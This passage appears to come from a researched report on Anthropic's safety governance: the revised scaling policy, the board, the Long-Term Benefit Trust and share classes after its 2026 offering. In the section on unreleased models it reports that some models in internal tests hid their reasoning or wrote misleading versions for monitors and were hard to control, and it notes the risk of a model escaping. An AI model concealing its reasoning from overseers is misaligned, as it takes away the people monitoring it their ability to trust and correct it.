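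Karnofsky thinks the commitment to pause did harm even though Anthropic never acted on it. People understood the next safety level to require protection from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the thresholds for that level within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then without a pause, perhaps for years, or a comparable slowdown. Staff who assessed a new model therefore knew that finding it had reached a threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

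He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone. When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help an amateur build a biological or chemical weapon. Nine months later, even after a randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that they would. He expects that a company that stopped work on evidence like this would look deluded and help its rivals.

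Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. Under METR's original description, a company could continue if others raced ahead, as long as it told its staff, its board and governments that what it was doing was no longer safe. He accepts that many people thought Anthropic had made a stricter commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for the misunderstanding.

Some critics deny that they misunderstood the policy. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to that. Another said people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. But the critics have a good point about the rule, because if Anthropic's leaders could rewrite it once they no longer thought a pause was wise, it committed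 them to pausing only when they wanted to.

The timing also looks bad, because two weeks before the revision Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would not have triggered the pause Karnofsky feared, but crossing the next one might have. He answers that waiting until the last moment to revise the policy would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

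Karnofsky, a safety researcher, asked for the revision and got it, so this was not a case of executives overruling their safety staff. But the change suited the company, in which he has a large financial stake, and competitive pressure was part of his reasoning, because a pause would have been so damaging mainly if rivals kept going. He probably influenced when Anthropic changed the policy and what replaced it. It is much less likely that Anthropic would have stopped for years if he had argued the other way. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down much because of a policy like this.

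### What the rules did change

The best-documented success comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Karnofsky helped to replace. He credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers worked on Constitutional Classifiers largely because the RSP required strong defences. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models ran them too. Most of these people had other work. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal that leadership supported, only some of them would have helped, and the defences would have stayed weak.

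This is a first-hand account of what caused the decision, and it includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Karnofsky also had no reason to overstate the old rules' benefits, since he was explaining why he wanted to scrap much of them. He isn't sure the safeguards were worth all the effort. Anthropic also credits the RSP for the safeguards and says it put them in place at reasonable cost. Its safety staff therefore secured a real restriction on how people could use its models, at a cost the company could easily bear.

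The new policy relies on the same mechanism, with goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. Just over five weeks after publishing its first Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals, by launching some ambitious security research projects and by finishing an internal report on how long it keeps data. It then set more detailed goals for the research. These early results are hard to judge, because a company can launch a project in five weeks without giving up much.

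The RSP's effects outside Anthropic went beyond the similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws do not include the promise to pause, but Anthropic says they require companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The clearest change at OpenAI in 2024 was to its agreements with departing employees. They had to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and keep it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares under it and was fixing the paperwork. The order of events suggests that bad publicity led to the change after internal complaints had failed to, though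 someone with access to the agreements presumably showed them to Vox, so insiders may deserve part of the credit. OpenAI gave up little by making the change, but it became easier for outsiders to learn what was going on there. Anthropic's 2026 policy likewise rules out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

### Doubts about the strongest models

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to release their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version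 of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security. Of these steps, the delay comes closest to a real sacrifice, but Anthropic did not say how long it lasted, what it cost, or whether safety staff had asked for it, so we can't tell whether those staff changed the decision. As of early December, neither company appears to have announced that it was shelving a model or halting training because of its employees' concerns.

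Keeping the models in-house would also be only a partial remedy. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and its 2023 policy treated merely possessing a dangerous model as a risk, because someone might steal it or it might escape.

Anthropic's staff can read nearly everything in the company's Risk Reports, including passages it withholds from the public, and can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. But under the February 2026 rules, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a report is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

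## Can Anthropic's Trust overrule its executives and investors?

Anthropic's executives seldom need the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for a decision about a model. The Trust's broader power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees are outsiders, so they can help a safety researcher win an argument only if they hear about it, take the researcher's side, and have directors who will act.

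### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must legally balance shareholders' interests, the interests of anyone else the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its November share offering, gives this purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

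This duty protects directors more than it restrains them. If they delay a profitable model because it looks dangerous, investors will find it hard to sue them over the lost profit. But they don't have to delay it, because the law lets them decide how much weight to give each interest. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is neglecting humanity can't.

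### How the Trust works

Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with no money at stake would choose most of the company's directors. It has posts for five trustees, who hold no equity in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Executives therefore hear about a new trustee in advance but cannot veto the choice. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. A complacent group of trustees could, however, keep appointing people like themselves.

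The Trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which only lets it elect and remove directors and carries no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors, with the number due to rise to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect four of seven. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority of the board. The other Trust appointees still serving in October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.

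Trustees cannot order the company to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and executives and, if their advice is ignored, replace directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can also block important company decisions. The accounts are compatible if the Trust has vetoes over a few specific matters. It has one such veto under the RSP, when executives rely on the danger of rivals' models.

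### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of stock, and only Class A is on sale to the public:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
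| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors the Trust does not choose and decides most other shareholder business. The co-founders win it whenever most of them agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if they cannot agree, their Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Ordinary stockholders would then decide. Class F disappears if fewer than three of the seven co-founders are left at the company for 90 days, while Class T has no expiry date.

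Investors are the weakest group in this arrangement. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, holders of preferred stock elected one director before the offering, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. They no longer have that guaranteed seat, because the founders' share now decides all three elections. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they generally would not affect the outcome of any vote.

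Investors and suppliers can still pressure the company without votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, out of commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Several suppliers now also own shares, and their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them as leverage. But if the board wanted to stop selling new models for a year, Anthropic would still have to pay for chips ordered on the assumption of rapid growth. The offering and the private share sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic could pay those bills for a while without asking investors for more.

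### When employees decide

The Trust needs extra approval for only one of its four board seats, which the company calls the "designated" seat. If the Trust appoints the designated director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

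One seat can be decisive on a board of seven, because a majority takes four votes. If the committee objects and employees side with it, the Trust can be sure of only three directors, the same number the founders elect.

The committee that can challenge the Trust includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies that one party controls. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust controls the board. The exemption allows Anthropic to put an executive on the committee.

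The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He is right about the designated seat, and therefore about the Trust's majority. But the founders and employees could not use this rule to remove the Trust's other three directors or to pick their own candidate for the designated seat.

Class E stock also gives safety researchers a little formal power, because they can vote with the other employees. But they can't call a vote themselves, and they would be a minority of the voters. Many of their colleagues own shares and would lose money if a new director slowed the company down. TechCrunch's reporters saw the Class E rule as a way to formalize the kind of employee power that brought Altman back to OpenAI.

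The rule could also help the Trust. If it won an employee vote over the designated director, it would have some evidence, before any larger fight, that the staff would not walk out.

### An empty seat

In October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats on the board was vacant. The Trust's appointees were Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and the other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi. The Trust still had the right to elect a majority, but its appointees were only half of the serving directors.

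Suppose the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had wanted to release it. According to loops, the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, so the release would have gone ahead. With a fourth Trust director who favoured the delay, it would have passed by four votes to three. Even with every seat filled, the Trust's side would lose such a vote if one of its directors agreed with the executives.

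The Trust can end this problem by filling the vacancy. But if the vacancy is in the designated seat, the nominating committee could refuse the candidate and force an employee vote first. The seat was still empty when TechCrunch described the board in late October. The tie-break rule may also have changed, because Anthropic adopted a new charter for the offering. If the rule survived, a vacancy on the Trust's side gives the chief executive the deciding vote whenever the board splits this way.

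One of the Trust's five posts was also vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, so the four trustees could themselves split evenly over whom to appoint.

### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics suspected for years that the Trust had no real power, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs it. The company had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but outsiders did not know how large. If a few big investors could gather enough votes, they might abolish a Trust whose decisions they disliked.

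The public charter did not settle whether stockholders could abolish the Trust without its consent. As loops worked out, the charter let them convert Class T shares into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed, so any such power had to be in the unpublished agreement. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

Four days later Anthropic filed its S-1, which disclosed more of the Trust's terms. The Trust lasts until holders of 85 percent of the common stock vote to end it, or until it chooses to dissolve with the board's approval, according to 凤凰网. The seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. If they wanted to keep the Trust, holders of about 94 percent of the remaining stock would have to vote to end it, and many small shareholders never vote. Investors therefore have little chance of abolishing the Trust unless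 the founders join them.

The offering therefore weakened the old criticism, at least as it applies to investors. But critics worried about executives now have a more specific complaint, that executives can contest the one seat the Trust needs for its majority.

Some people worry instead that a body like the Trust could be too independent. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, independent directors were left to guard its social mission. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that these directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it cost Unilever, and that Unilever could not easily remove them. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered, but people who want the Trust to stop a dangerous model should hope it has this kind of independence.

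Defenders of the Trust can point to the information it receives. Under the May 2025 version of the RSP, executives who judged existing safeguards good enough for a new model had to share that decision and the report behind it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board also had to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

Seeing reports gives the Trust much less power than being able to stop a release would. Executives sign off on the reports, so a trustee who reads nothing else will mostly learn about risks that management has already accepted. To find out that a safety researcher disagrees, the trustee needs to see the internal objections or talk to the researcher. Sharing reports with the Trust is most useful if staff use the process to make their objections known.

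The Trust could also influence decisions without using its votes. Executives who know that the trustees could change the board may drop a plan before anyone objects. Outsiders would have no way to see this influence, and it would depend on executives believing that the trustees might act.

### Who the trustees are

The first five trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the original five still serving. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation, and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

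The other three trustees come from national security, economics and physics. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security, joined in October. 杨 reports in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was still a trustee when Bernanke joined. Cuéllar had left by October.

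Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The announcement of Bernanke's appointment fits that description, since Daniela Amodei said in it that his judgment would help the company respond to AI's effects on workers and economies but did not mention the danger of losing control of AI (Anthropic (2026)).

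Experience outside AI may still be useful. The trustees' main job is to choose directors and, if necessary, stand up to a successful company, and someone who ran a central bank through a financial crisis has practice making unpopular decisions. But suppose a safety researcher reports that a model is hiding its reasoning, and the executives reply that the problem is minor. Christiano could have judged the evidence himself. The current trustees would probably need an expert to tell them who was right, and most experts who have seen the model are Anthropic employees.

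The directors they have chosen are also outsiders. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who comes from the drug industry, and Liddell, who comes from corporate finance and government. Narasimhan's experience in a business where regulators can refuse to approve a product is useful for judging a release. But neither director has worked as an AI safety researcher, so someone inside the company who raises a warning may have to convince two groups of outsiders before it changes a decision.

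There is no public record of the Trust opposing management, whether by removing a director against the executives' wishes, forcing an employee vote or objecting to a release. The board unanimously dropped the commitment to pause, so the directors the Trust had elected by then sided with the executives. They may have thought the change was right, as Karnofsky did. Any trustee who disagreed has not said so in public.
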